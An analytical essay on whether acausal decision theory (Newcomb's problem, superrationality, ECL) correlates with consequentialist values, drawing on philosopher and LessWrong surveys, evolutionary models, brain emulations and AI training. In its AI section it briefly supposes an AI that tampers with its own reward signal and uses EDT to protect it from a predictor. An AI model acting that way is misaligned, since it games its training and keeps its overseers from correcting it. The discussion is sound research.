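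A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation between two answers. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists every notable coefficient of 0.1 or more between answers in the 2009 survey. Seven of them involve Newcomb's problem. Philosophers who took one box were slightly more likely to think that the present moment is objectively special (0.141), that the mind is not physical (0.139) and that classical logic is wrong (0.136). Those who took both boxes were slightly more likely to be atheists (0.125). The highest of the seven, 0.15, is between taking one box and identifying with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

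Consequentialism is not among the seven, and neither is any answer to the trolley problem. Oesterheld had already inferred that the correlation between answers to Newcomb's problem and the trolley problem was too weak to report. PhilPapers also left out some pairs because they were redundant or trivial, but the pairing of consequentialism with Newcomb's problem is neither, so its correlation was almost certainly between −0.1 and 0.1. By comparison, the correlation between consequentialism and diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five was 0.284.

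Of the 490 philosophers who chose between one box and two, about 40% took one box. If we treat both questions as yes-or-no, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that roughly 47% of consequentialists took one box, compared with 37% of everyone else. In a sample this size, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.09 or more in either direction one time in twenty. The survey therefore rules out a strong association among these philosophers, but we can't tell from it whether there is a weak one or none.

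If there was a weak association, it may have been negative. Consequentialists were more likely than others to be atheists (0.218) and to think that the mind is physical (0.252), and philosophers with those views leaned towards taking both boxes.

PhilPapers repeated the survey in 2020 with a broader group of departments. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.2% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem favoured one box and 39.0% favoured two. Of the 1,741 who answered the question on ethics, 30.6% endorsed consequentialism. Respondents could endorse several theories, and 21.4% endorsed consequentialism alone. PhilPapers warns against comparing these figures with those from 2009, because the populations differ.

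A commenter on the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found 17 groups in the published tables in which one-boxers were at least as common as two-boxers. Virtue ethicists were one of these groups, with 112 for one box and 100 for two. The list didn't include consequentialists or deontologists, so in both groups most of those who chose a side took both boxes. Among philosophers who chose a side, 53% of virtue ethicists took one box, compared with about 41% of everyone else.

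Other commenters guessed at the reason, and the counts fit all of their guesses equally well. Virtue ethicists may have looser ties to analytic philosophy, where most of the arguments for taking both boxes come from. They may like the idea of being the kind of person who gets the million, or think taking the second box is greedy. Consequentialists may be so used to asking what an act causes that they find CDT natural. If this last guess is right, consequentialist ethics makes people less likely to reason acausally, at least in philosophy departments.

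Like consequentialists, specialists in decision theory lean towards taking two boxes. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, they favoured two boxes more strongly than specialists in any other field. In 2009, they were also somewhat more likely than other philosophers to be consequentialists (a correlation of 0.136). So the philosophers who know most about acausal theories tend to reject them, and a fair number are consequentialists anyway.

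### Why people take one box

Not everyone who takes one box reasons acausally, which limits what we can learn from these surveys. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which some students favoured one box, but few of them followed EDT. Many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured one box when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that case, since the agent can already see whether the million is there.

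The students argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor puts the million in. An updateless agent could argue the same, but so could a follower of CDT who can commit before the prediction. Someone who takes one box may therefore follow EDT or UDT, or she may be thinking causally about an earlier moment than the one the problem describes. She may also just think it unseemly to take the extra $1,000.

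The question about ethics is also an imperfect measure of what philosophers value. PhilPapers asked which moral theory they accept, and a philosopher can accept consequentialism but mainly want her own comfort, or reject it but care a great deal about suffering far away.

Imperfect measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Statisticians commonly use the approximation

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(a × b)

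where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the shares of the variation in people's answers that reflect what we want to measure. If both reliabilities were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.25 between acausal reasoning and consequentialist values would appear as 0.1. Nobody knows the actual reliabilities, so a moderate association among philosophers remains possible.

### A community that teaches both views

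One-boxers and consequentialists are both much more common on LessWrong than in a philosophy department. In the site's 2012 survey, 735 respondents (62%) described themselves as consequentialists, while 14% chose virtue ethics and 4.2% chose deontology. In the 2012 and 2013 surveys, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers about ten to one.

But the same writers taught both views there. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, argued for taking one box and for a broadly consequentialist ethics. Nearly every post on decision theory either defended taking one box or assumed it. A reader could pick up both views at about the same time without either influencing the other.

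For example, suppose that 90% of a community's members take one box and 70% are consequentialists, while 40% of outsiders take one box and 25% are consequentialists. Suppose also that the two views are unrelated within each group. If a researcher surveys 1,000 people from each group and combines the answers, she will find that 730 of the 1,300 one-boxers (56%) are consequentialists, compared with 220 of the 700 two-boxers (31%). This difference could mislead her, because it comes entirely from combining the two groups.

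A better test compares people within the community. A reader did this with the 2012 data in a comment on *LessWrong survey results: do ethical theories affect behavior?*. Consequentialists were more likely than others to choose a side on Newcomb's problem, instead of saying that they were unsure or giving no answer. Among people who chose a side, consequentialists were not significantly more likely to take one box (p = 0.243).

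This is the most direct evidence we have about the association, but the test was weak. Ten out of eleven people gave the same answer, which leaves little variation to explain. Suppose that 800 people chose a side and 500 of them were consequentialists. If 92% of the consequentialists and 89% of the others took one box, a test with this sample size would usually miss the difference, though it would almost certainly detect a gap of ten percentage points.

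The 2012 data also suggest that members acquired consequentialism along with other views common on LessWrong. Consequentialists had read more of the community's core essays, attended more meetups, and gave higher probabilities to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and to our living in a simulation. They were no more likely than others to have given to charity in the past year (60.9% against 60.7%), but they were much more likely to have given to two organisations close to the site (15.1% against 5.6%). When a commenter controlled for involvement with LessWrong, this second gap shrank and was only borderline significant. Involvement probably explains much of the link between consequentialism and other opinions common on the site, and it could easily explain a link with one-boxing.

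In the 2009 survey, religious philosophers were more likely than atheists to favour one box and less likely to be consequentialists. LessWrong users have also tended to favour one box, although most are atheists and the two groups have almost opposite views on ethics. Their agreement would be surprising if taking one box depended much on consequentialist values.

### Do ordinary people reason acausally?

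Most people have never studied decision theory, but they might still reason acausally. In 1974, *Scientific American* invited readers to send in their answers to Newcomb's problem. Of the 652 who did, 483 (74%) said they would take one box. Nobody asked these readers about their ethics, and because they chose to write in, they may not be typical even of the magazine's audience.

Only six of Hofstadter's twenty players cooperated, and several of them did so for reasons other than superrational reasoning. Under the simplified payoffs of the donation game, each defector would have earned $17 and each cooperator $10, whereas everyone would have earned $38 if all twenty had cooperated. Superrational reasoning seems to have been rare, even among clever people with plenty of time to think.

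A better-known experiment gives the opposite impression. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) had people play prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes told a player what the other had chosen. When players learned that the other had defected, 97% defected. When they learned that the other had cooperated, 84% did, and when they learned nothing, only 63% did.

This is odd according to causal decision theory, because a player who would defect on hearing either piece of news should also defect without hearing any. But we would expect it from people who follow EDT, since a player's choice stops being evidence about the other player's choice once she knows what the other did. Reciprocity explains the result less easily. Someone who wants to return kindness should cooperate most when she knows that the other player has cooperated, yet only 16% cooperated then, compared with 37% when they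 didn't know what the other player had done.

Shafir and Tversky had other explanations. One is that people who don't know which situation they are in may fail to think each one through. A player would see the case for defecting if she considered the two possibilities separately, but while both remain open, she mainly notices that mutual cooperation is good for everybody. Another is "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something already settled, although they would deny believing this. Oesterheld discusses the experiment because quasi-magical thinking and superrationality can lead to the same choice. They differ in whether the player would stand by her reasoning after reflecting on it.

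One could distinguish these explanations by varying how similar the players are. A follower of EDT should cooperate more often with someone who thinks like her than with a random stranger. If people cooperate just because they haven't worked through the possibilities, similarity should matter much less.

Shafir and Tversky called this kind of choice "nonconsequential", meaning that people don't work out what follows from each possible state of affairs. The word has nothing to do with ethics here, and the experiment does not show which players were selfish and which were altruists. If acausal reasoning explains the extra cooperation, the people who reasoned this way were playing for their own points, and we still don't know whether they cared about outcomes more than the other players did.

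### What people want of future societies

The other half of the question is how far ordinary people have consequentialist values. Research on the kind of society they hope for provides some evidence. Oesterheld uses such research to estimate what human cooperators would want distant agents to bring about.

Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) ran eight studies in which people imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of marijuana, looser abortion laws or successful action against climate change. The participants rated how that society would differ from today's in problems such as crime and inequality, progress in areas such as education and technology, people's values, and their character, including warmth, morality and competence. Bain and colleagues then compared these ratings with whether the participants supported the change now.

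How caring and moral they expected people to become was the only factor consistently linked to people's support across the topics. Someone who thought a change would make people kinder tended to favour it, even after the researchers accounted for what she expected to happen to crime or technology.

This concern is about outcomes: when judging a future society, the participants wanted its people to be a certain way, even though they will never meet most of them. That is a consequentialist value under the definition by motives. The results therefore support Oesterheld's view that many people who are not consequentialists in ethics care about some outcomes that ECL could promote.

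This concern with character is not utilitarian, though. A classical utilitarian values kindness only because it makes lives go better, so she should care at least as much about poverty, disease and violence. The participants' support for a change was more consistently linked to how they expected it to affect people's character than to how they expected it to affect those problems. Some may have assumed that kind people make a happy society, in which case they could have been closer to utilitarianism than their answers suggest. Others may have favoured a change first and then imagined that people would be nicer under it.

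The studies were also about the participants' own society a few decades from now, so they don't show whether the concern extends to distant places. And Bain and colleagues didn't ask about Newcomb's problem, so their results don't show whether people who reason acausally have such hopes more often than others.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question for humans by measuring acausal reasoning and consequentialism in the same people, in a population where few have met the arguments for either. They would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. They should not rely on Newcomb's problem alone. Each participant could also play several donation games for real money, some with people very similar to her and some with people chosen at random. In some games, she would learn what the others had done before she chose. If she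 cooperates mainly with similar people whose choices she doesn't yet know, she is probably reasoning as EDT recommends. If she cooperates in every version, she may just be generous.

The questions about values should separate caring about outcomes from being kind. For example, researchers could ask a player whether she would tell one lie to prevent five other people from lying, and how much of her winnings she would give up to improve a place she will never hear from again. A purely selfish player would give up nothing in the second case, however she reasoned, unless she had reason to expect similar people to help her in return.

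Such a survey would show whether the two go together in humans, but not why. To find out why, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a course on acausal decision theory that leaves out ethics or to an equally long course on something unrelated, then compare their values some months later. If the course persuaded a fifth of its students and a quarter of those then became consequentialists, the share of consequentialists would rise by only five percentage points, say from 30% to 35%. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to detect this reliably. They should also run the experiment in reverse, by teaching consequentialist ethics and then testing how people play the donation games, because people's values may influence how they reason about decisions more than their reasoning influences their values.

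## What values should we expect in evolved species, emulations and AI systems?

We can't survey alien species or future AI systems, so we have to ask whether the processes that might lead them to reason acausally also tend to make them consequentialists. Natural selection matters most, since Oesterheld expects almost every agent in a large universe to have evolved or to descend from creatures that did.

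### Partly Kantian preferences

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) showed in *Homo Moralis* that it often would not produce egoists. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game. Each acts on her own preferences, which her partner cannot see, and preferences that earn higher payoffs become more common.

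The outcome depends on how often similar individuals meet. Suppose a few mutants have different preferences from everyone else. The index of assortativity, σ, is in effect the probability that a mutant's partner is also a mutant. If partners meet at random, σ is 0. In the working paper that preceded the article, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate that σ is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings, if parents pair up at random and a child is equally likely to inherit either parent's preferences. Preferences can also spread by teaching. If schools teach people how to treat business partners, σ among new graduates is the share who go into business with a former schoolmate.

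Under some technical conditions, selection favours people who maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where x is what a player does, y is what her partner does, and π(x, y) is her payoff. The first term is selfish. The second is the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does, and its weight κ is her degree of morality. When κ is 0 she is an ordinary egoist, and when it is 1 she does whatever would be best if everyone did likewise. The stable degree of morality equals σ.

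This is because a rare mutant who plays x among residents who play y meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise. Her average payoff is therefore (1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x). Residents with κ = σ maximise this same quantity, so a mutant who behaves differently can't do better than they do.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and her partner gets 2. Players can cooperate with any probability they choose. With these payoffs, people whose κ is 1/4 or less never cooperate, and people whose κ is 2/3 or more always do. Siblings with a κ of 1/2 cooperate two thirds of the time.

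A selfish follower of EDT could arrive at the same formula. If she thinks her partner will copy her with probability κ and otherwise play y, then u(x, y) is her expected payoff. But a person with Kantian preferences need not believe that anyone will copy her. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to many players by supposing that each of the others switches to a consumer's strategy with probability κ, and describes this supposition as only a way of expressing the consumer's preferences. A person with such preferences can follow CDT and still cooperate, because her values lead her to the same choice that EDT would lead an egoist to make.

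A species with both Kantian preferences and acausal reasoning would count similarity twice. Suppose two siblings have a κ of 1/2 and follow EDT, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will copy her. Each then gives π(x, x) a weight of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In the prisoner's dilemma they always cooperate, and a mutant who cooperated half the time would outcompete them. So the more Kantian a species' preferences are, the less it may gain from acausal reasoning. If anything, this would make the two less likely to occur together.

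### Kantians and altruists

Partly Kantian preferences differ from caring about other people. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. One of them is certain to choose B.

When her partner chooses B, a full altruist, who values her partner's payoff as much as her own, also chooses B, because their payoffs then total 2 rather than 0. A full Kantian chooses A, because she would get 2 if both chose A and only 1 if both chose B. Since her partner chose B, both players get nothing. In general, a player with a degree of morality κ values A at 2κ and B at 1, so she chooses A if κ is above 1/2. An altruist chooses B whatever weight she gives to her partner's payoff.

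The selfish follower of EDT agrees with the altruist here, because she knows that her partner will choose B. She would choose A only if she didn't know her partner's choice and thought the two of them were likely to choose the same option.

Alger and Weibull describe a country whose inhabitants would rather meet a selfish visitor than a Kantian one. Host and visitor each play strategy A or B. If both play A, each gets 0.5, which is one of the values Alger and Weibull allow. If one plays A and the other plays B, the A player gets 2 and the B player gets 1. If both play B, they get nothing. The inhabitants always play A. A selfish visitor plays B, because that gives her 1 instead of 0.5, and her host gets 2. An altruistic visitor also plays B. A full Kantian plays A 60% of the time, because that would be best if everyone did it, and her host gets only 1.1 on average.

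The altruist cares about what happens to both players, so her values are consequentialist. The Kantian doesn't care about this, because she only wants to act in a way that would give a high payoff if others did the same. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) still classifies Kantian preferences as outcome-based when the payoffs are sums of money. This is a broader sense of caring about outcomes, since someone can have outcome-based preferences without caring whether anyone else is paid.

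We often can't tell altruists from Kantians by watching what they do. When people contribute to a shared project with diminishing returns, an altruist who gives her partner's payoff a weight of 1/2 contributes as much in equilibrium as a Kantian with a κ of 1/2. Biologists who saw an alien species share its food would not know whether its preferences were altruistic or Kantian.

Neither kind of preference would have to extend very far. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within her family, where σ is high, and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. Oesterheld points out that, in principle, selection across the whole multiverse favours creatures who help the genes of similar reasoners elsewhere. But he suspects that almost no creature with at most human abilities can benefit genes outside its own surroundings. If so, natural selection would not directly favour universe-wide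 values, although they could still arise as a by-product of more local ones.

### Acausal conduct without acausal reasoning

Oesterheld imagines a planet on which near-copies of agents regularly appear and play games such as the donation game with one another. Agents with higher payoffs get more copies. Suppose each group of twenty consists of copies of one agent. Superrational agents then earn $38 each and CDT agents earn $5. If superrational agents start as 1% of the population and the number of copies is proportional to earnings, their share rises to about 7% after one generation, 37% after two and 82% after three.

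The agents who take over this planet may be entirely selfish. They also may not understand decision theory, because an agent born with an urge to cooperate with anyone who closely resembles it would spread just as fast. Oesterheld calls such urges hard-wired alternatives to superrationality. He notes that Earth resembles this planet in some ways, since parents have and raise children who are like them. Yet most people do not seem to reason superrationally, which he takes as evidence that superrationality matters little on Earth.

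*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Alger and Weibull's work. When similar types meet often enough, evolution can select for the cooperation that the Golden Rule recommends in social dilemmas, without anyone consciously following it.

Selection can also work through prediction. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, a man is dying in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of character will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. An egoist who follows CDT would not pay, so the driver leaves him behind. She rescues an updateless egoist, who pays because that is the best policy. She also rescues a man who has never thought about policies but can't bear to break his word.

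A post on LessWrong, *Morality as Parfitian-Filtered Decision Theory*, applies this to evolution. If creatures have often had to pass such tests, selection can build in the conduct that an acausal theory would recommend without building in the reasoning, for example by giving them a conscience. The man who keeps his word cares about his own conduct, so selection has in his case produced a non-consequentialist who doesn't reason acausally. If he instead followed CDT and wanted only to do the most good, he might break his promise to give the $1,000 to famine relief, so the driver would not have rescued him.

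An inherited urge to help others can lead to different choices than reasoning from EDT in new situations. Someone with an urge to help people who resemble her may feel nothing about a counterpart in another galaxy, while a person who follows EDT can work out that the counterpart's choice correlates with hers. Natural selection could therefore lead a species to act as acausal reasoning recommends in its own environment, yet leave it with no interest in ECL.

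### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take the way people meet as given, but people and animals often choose their partners. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model a population whose members can leave a partner for one who suits them better. Selfish preferences can fail in this model because selfish pairs may get stuck in arrangements that produce less than they could. A preference for maximising the pair's total payoff avoids this problem. Wang and Wu compare this preference to utilitarianism, but it has a different weakness.

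Suppose two partners can produce 10 units if one of them does all the unpleasant work, with the worker getting 1 and the other getting 9. If they share the work, they produce 8 and get 4 each. A person who cares only about the total accepts the first arrangement even when she is always the one who gets 1. A selfish partner will take the 9 and leave more descendants than she does.

Wang and Wu find two kinds of preferences that avoid both problems. People with the first kind insist on an efficient arrangement and, among those, want the one that gives them the most. People with the second kind want to maximise the pair's total payoff when their partner shares their preferences, but get nothing they value from dealing with anyone else. When people can't see one another's preferences, only this second, parochial kind keeps its advantage in general. People who have it behave like utilitarians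 within their group but are indifferent to outsiders. If this is typical of evolution, we should expect many species to care about outcomes, but few to care about them impartially.

Experiments suggest that humans are also wary of consequentialists as partners. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber et al., 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants in total. Some participants read about people who would or would not harm one person to save many. They consistently rated those who refused as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in economic games.

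The studies also covered people who help strangers at the expense of those close to them. In the first study, 192 participants read one of two stories. In one, Janet can spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In the other, Susan has won $2,000 and can pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a woman who helped her relative at 6.1 as both a potential friend and a potential spouse, compared with 5.1 and 4.9 for a woman who helped strangers. They considered both women equally moral and equally suitable as a boss, but thought the one who helped strangers would make a better political leader (5.1 compared with 4.5).

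Everett and colleagues suggest that such preferences could explain why most people have non-consequentialist intuitions. You have reason not to choose a friend who would steal your laptop whenever the money could save a child's life. Over many generations, people who felt bound by promises and family ties would have had more partners. This pressure works entirely through cause and effect, so it affects agents whatever decision theory they follow. The studies show what participants recruited online say and do now, so they are only indirect evidence about our ancestors.

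An acausal theory could partly protect a consequentialist from this pressure. An updateless consequentialist may leave her friends' laptops alone because they can predict what she would do, just as the surgeon spares the healthy traveller. But people would still be suspicious of her if they judged her by her moral opinions and not by her conduct.

### Who comes across the idea

People also acquire values and ways of reasoning from one another. Oesterheld offers several conjectures about who is likely to come across ECL and take it seriously. People who think of goals as utility functions may see its importance more easily, since a utility function can cover distant places as easily as nearby ones. Once they notice that agents have preferences about one another's universes, they can see room for trade. He therefore expects AI researchers, game theorists and some ethicists to be prominent among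 the cooperators. He also thinks a shared compromise may come more naturally to people who know Rawls's veil of ignorance or utilitarian arguments about which action would be best if everyone took it.

These conjectures are plausible, but they don't all support consequentialism. A game theorist can write a utility function for someone who cares only about not lying, and Rawls was not a consequentialist. Other conjectures on Oesterheld's list are neutral between moral theories. He suggests that cooperation matters more to people whose values are unusual in their own civilisation, which would apply equally to a utilitarian among deontologists and a deontologist among utilitarians. He also expects an idea as odd as superrationality to attract people who are open-minded and more philosophical than practical.

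One of his observations suggests that today's cooperators are atypical. People who readily see themselves as similar to others should find it easier to believe that their choices are correlated with other people's, and he cites research suggesting that such people may tend to be conservative. But members of LessWrong and related communities, where acausal reasoning is common, are overwhelmingly liberal.

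Early adopters of an idea often differ from those who take it up later. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who needed unusual technical skills and were soon outnumbered by people who had none. Suppose that a quarter of a civilisation has universe-wide consequentialist values, and that these people are at first three times as likely as others to accept an acausal theory. They will make up half of those who accept it. If nearly everyone eventually accepts it, their share will fall back to a quarter, although nobody's values have changed. A civilisation that has known about acausal reasoning for a thousand years might therefore show no association between accepting it and having consequentialist values.

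### Brain emulations

Some future minds may be copies of evolved ones. A brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. The economist Robin Hanson calls such programs ems and has written a book about a society in which they do most of the work. Oesterheld argues in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that ems would probably take acausal theories more seriously than humans do.

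For humans, playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy is only a thought experiment, but somebody could copy an emulated woman 19 times and have all twenty play the donation game. Ordinary life would also give ems practice, because most would have many copies, some of which had shared all their experiences until recently. Such copies could trust one another more than strangers do, and might organise themselves into clans. But Oesterheld adds that acausal reasoning may matter less to ems than this suggests, because copies who meet repeatedly can also cooperate by rewarding and punishing one another.

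None of this requires ems to be consequentialists, since selfish players can cooperate too, but selection might still lead them to care about more than themselves. Employers would want copies for particular jobs, many of them short. An em who cared most about the survival of her own copy would refuse to make a copy that would be deleted when the job ended, and would lose the work to ems who didn't mind. Over time, most ems might come to care more about their clan than about any one copy, much as some people care more about a species than about the individual animals in it. Such ems would care about how part of the world goes, but their values would be closer to the parochial preferences in Wang and Wu's model than to utilitarianism.

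Oesterheld makes other guesses about the values of ems, many of which come from Hanson. Ems would have no reason to farm animals, so they might care about animals more than we do. But because they could control their virtual surroundings, they might rarely suffer, and so might care less about the suffering of others. If they were poor and faced fierce competition for work, they would have less to give away, and might put more value on honour, hard work, religion and authority. Several of these values concern how to live rather than which outcomes to bring about. Oesterheld says such arguments should change our probabilities by a few percentage points at most, so they are weak evidence about whether acausal reasoning and consequentialist values would go together.

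### AI systems and their makers

Designers, unlike natural selection, may try to choose both what an AI system values and how it makes decisions. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld thinks it plausible that very capable AI systems will reason acausally. Anyone who has an AI's code can read and copy it, so an AI may often deal with copies of itself or with agents that can predict its actions. Acausal theories would be useful to the AI in such cases, whatever its values.

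He expects the values of such systems to depend on what their makers value and on what is technically feasible. Makers who find their own values too complicated to specify may use a simple approximation, or tell the AI to learn them from evidence. Some failures would leave an AI with no interest in distant places. For example, if it learned to tamper with its own reward signal, it might care about little else. It could still use EDT to protect the signal from someone good at predicting its behaviour.

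Oesterheld notes that an AI's decision theory may result from choices about the system's architecture rather than being specified directly, so designers would have to find out what each choice implies. He also expects that some AI systems will not care about distant universes in a consequentialist way, and thinks this would be harder to influence than their decision theory. Designers could therefore build an AI that reasons acausally but has no use for ECL.

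Oesterheld doubts that the right decision theory would make an AI's original values unimportant, even though all cooperators are supposed to maximise the same compromise. Suppose 100 equally powerful civilisations each build one AI. Each civilisation determines all of the values that one AI pursues if the AIs don't cooperate, and about 1% of the values that all 100 pursue if they do, so its total influence is the same either way. If a civilisation with other values built an AI that valued only paperclips, its share of the compromise would go to paperclips.

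Cooperation between AI systems and evolved creatures is more doubtful. Oesterheld thinks our choices may correlate much less with those of AI systems than with those of other evolved minds, because AI systems are built differently. A superintelligent AI might also know so much about how evolved creatures behave that it would learn nothing new about them from its own choice. He argues, however, that it would probably think about superrationality before it learned all this, and that it should then commit to cooperating. If it did, it might respect our values even if its own were very alien, so we would be wrong to conclude from its conduct that it cared about us.

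### Training for goals, approval or rules

Developers can train an AI to achieve a result, win approval or follow rules, and the choice affects both its values and how its behavior reflects its decision theory.

An AI that wants to achieve a result, such as curing a disease, cares about how some part of the world goes, but it may not care about distant parts. Almost all training examples would concern places the AI can affect. An AI that wanted fewer sick people in our hospitals might therefore perform as well in training as one that wanted fewer sick people anywhere, though only the second would have a reason to take part in ECL.

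AI researchers call a system approval-directed if it aims for a high score from a supervisor, and Oesterheld has written a separate paper on the decision theory of such systems. They are a special case because their choices can depend on the supervisor's decision theory rather than their own. Suppose a supervisor who wants money has an AI choose for her in a version of Newcomb's problem. If she scores its choice before anyone opens the opaque box, and calculates the score using EDT, she gives it 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Even an AI that follows CDT will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. If she uses CDT instead, even an AI that follows EDT will take both. But if she waits until the boxes are open and awards a point for each dollar, the AI will take one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

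If the AI takes one box, its choice may therefore reflect its supervisor's decision theory rather than its own. Its behavior may likewise reflect its supervisor's values. An AI that cares only about its score has no interest in distant counterparts, who can't affect that score. But if its supervisor believes in ECL and gives points for helping distant agents, the AI will help them as diligently as a committed consequentialist would, and it will stop if a new supervisor gives no points for this.

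An AI guided by rules has more room to use an acausal decision theory than one guided by approval, because an AI that will never deceive anyone can still use EDT or FDT to choose among its honest options. Training an AI to be honest doesn't settle whether it should also want other systems to be honest.

Training can also select for acausal conduct, as evolution can. Suppose a developer tries out many versions of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma and keeps those with the highest scores. She will end up with cooperators if each version plays only against copies of itself (σ = 1), and with defectors if versions are paired at random (σ close to 0). The cooperators may have acquired an acausal decision theory, a Kantian preference or a simple habit of cooperating. As with human players, she could learn more by telling a cooperator that its opponent has already defected and seeing whether it still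 cooperates.

### Asking language models

Researchers can question language models about both decision theory and ethics, then compare the answers. In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions for language models. A researcher could put such questions to a model along with moral ones, such as whether to tell one lie to prevent five.

An association between one-boxing and consequentialism across models would be hard to interpret. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they could pick up both together, as readers of LessWrong may have done. Many models are also variants of one another, so fifty of them may provide far less evidence than fifty people would. A model that argues for one-boxing might not cooperate with a copy of itself during a task, so researchers would need to test its behavior as well as its opinions.

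One great advantage of models over human subjects is that they can be copied. A researcher who wants to know whether learning an acausal theory changes a mind's values can teach the theory to one of two identical copies of a model, then compare the two copies' values. Because the copies started out identical, she doesn't need thousands of them to average out differences in upbringing or temperament, though she should repeat the training several times in case the result of one run was a fluke.
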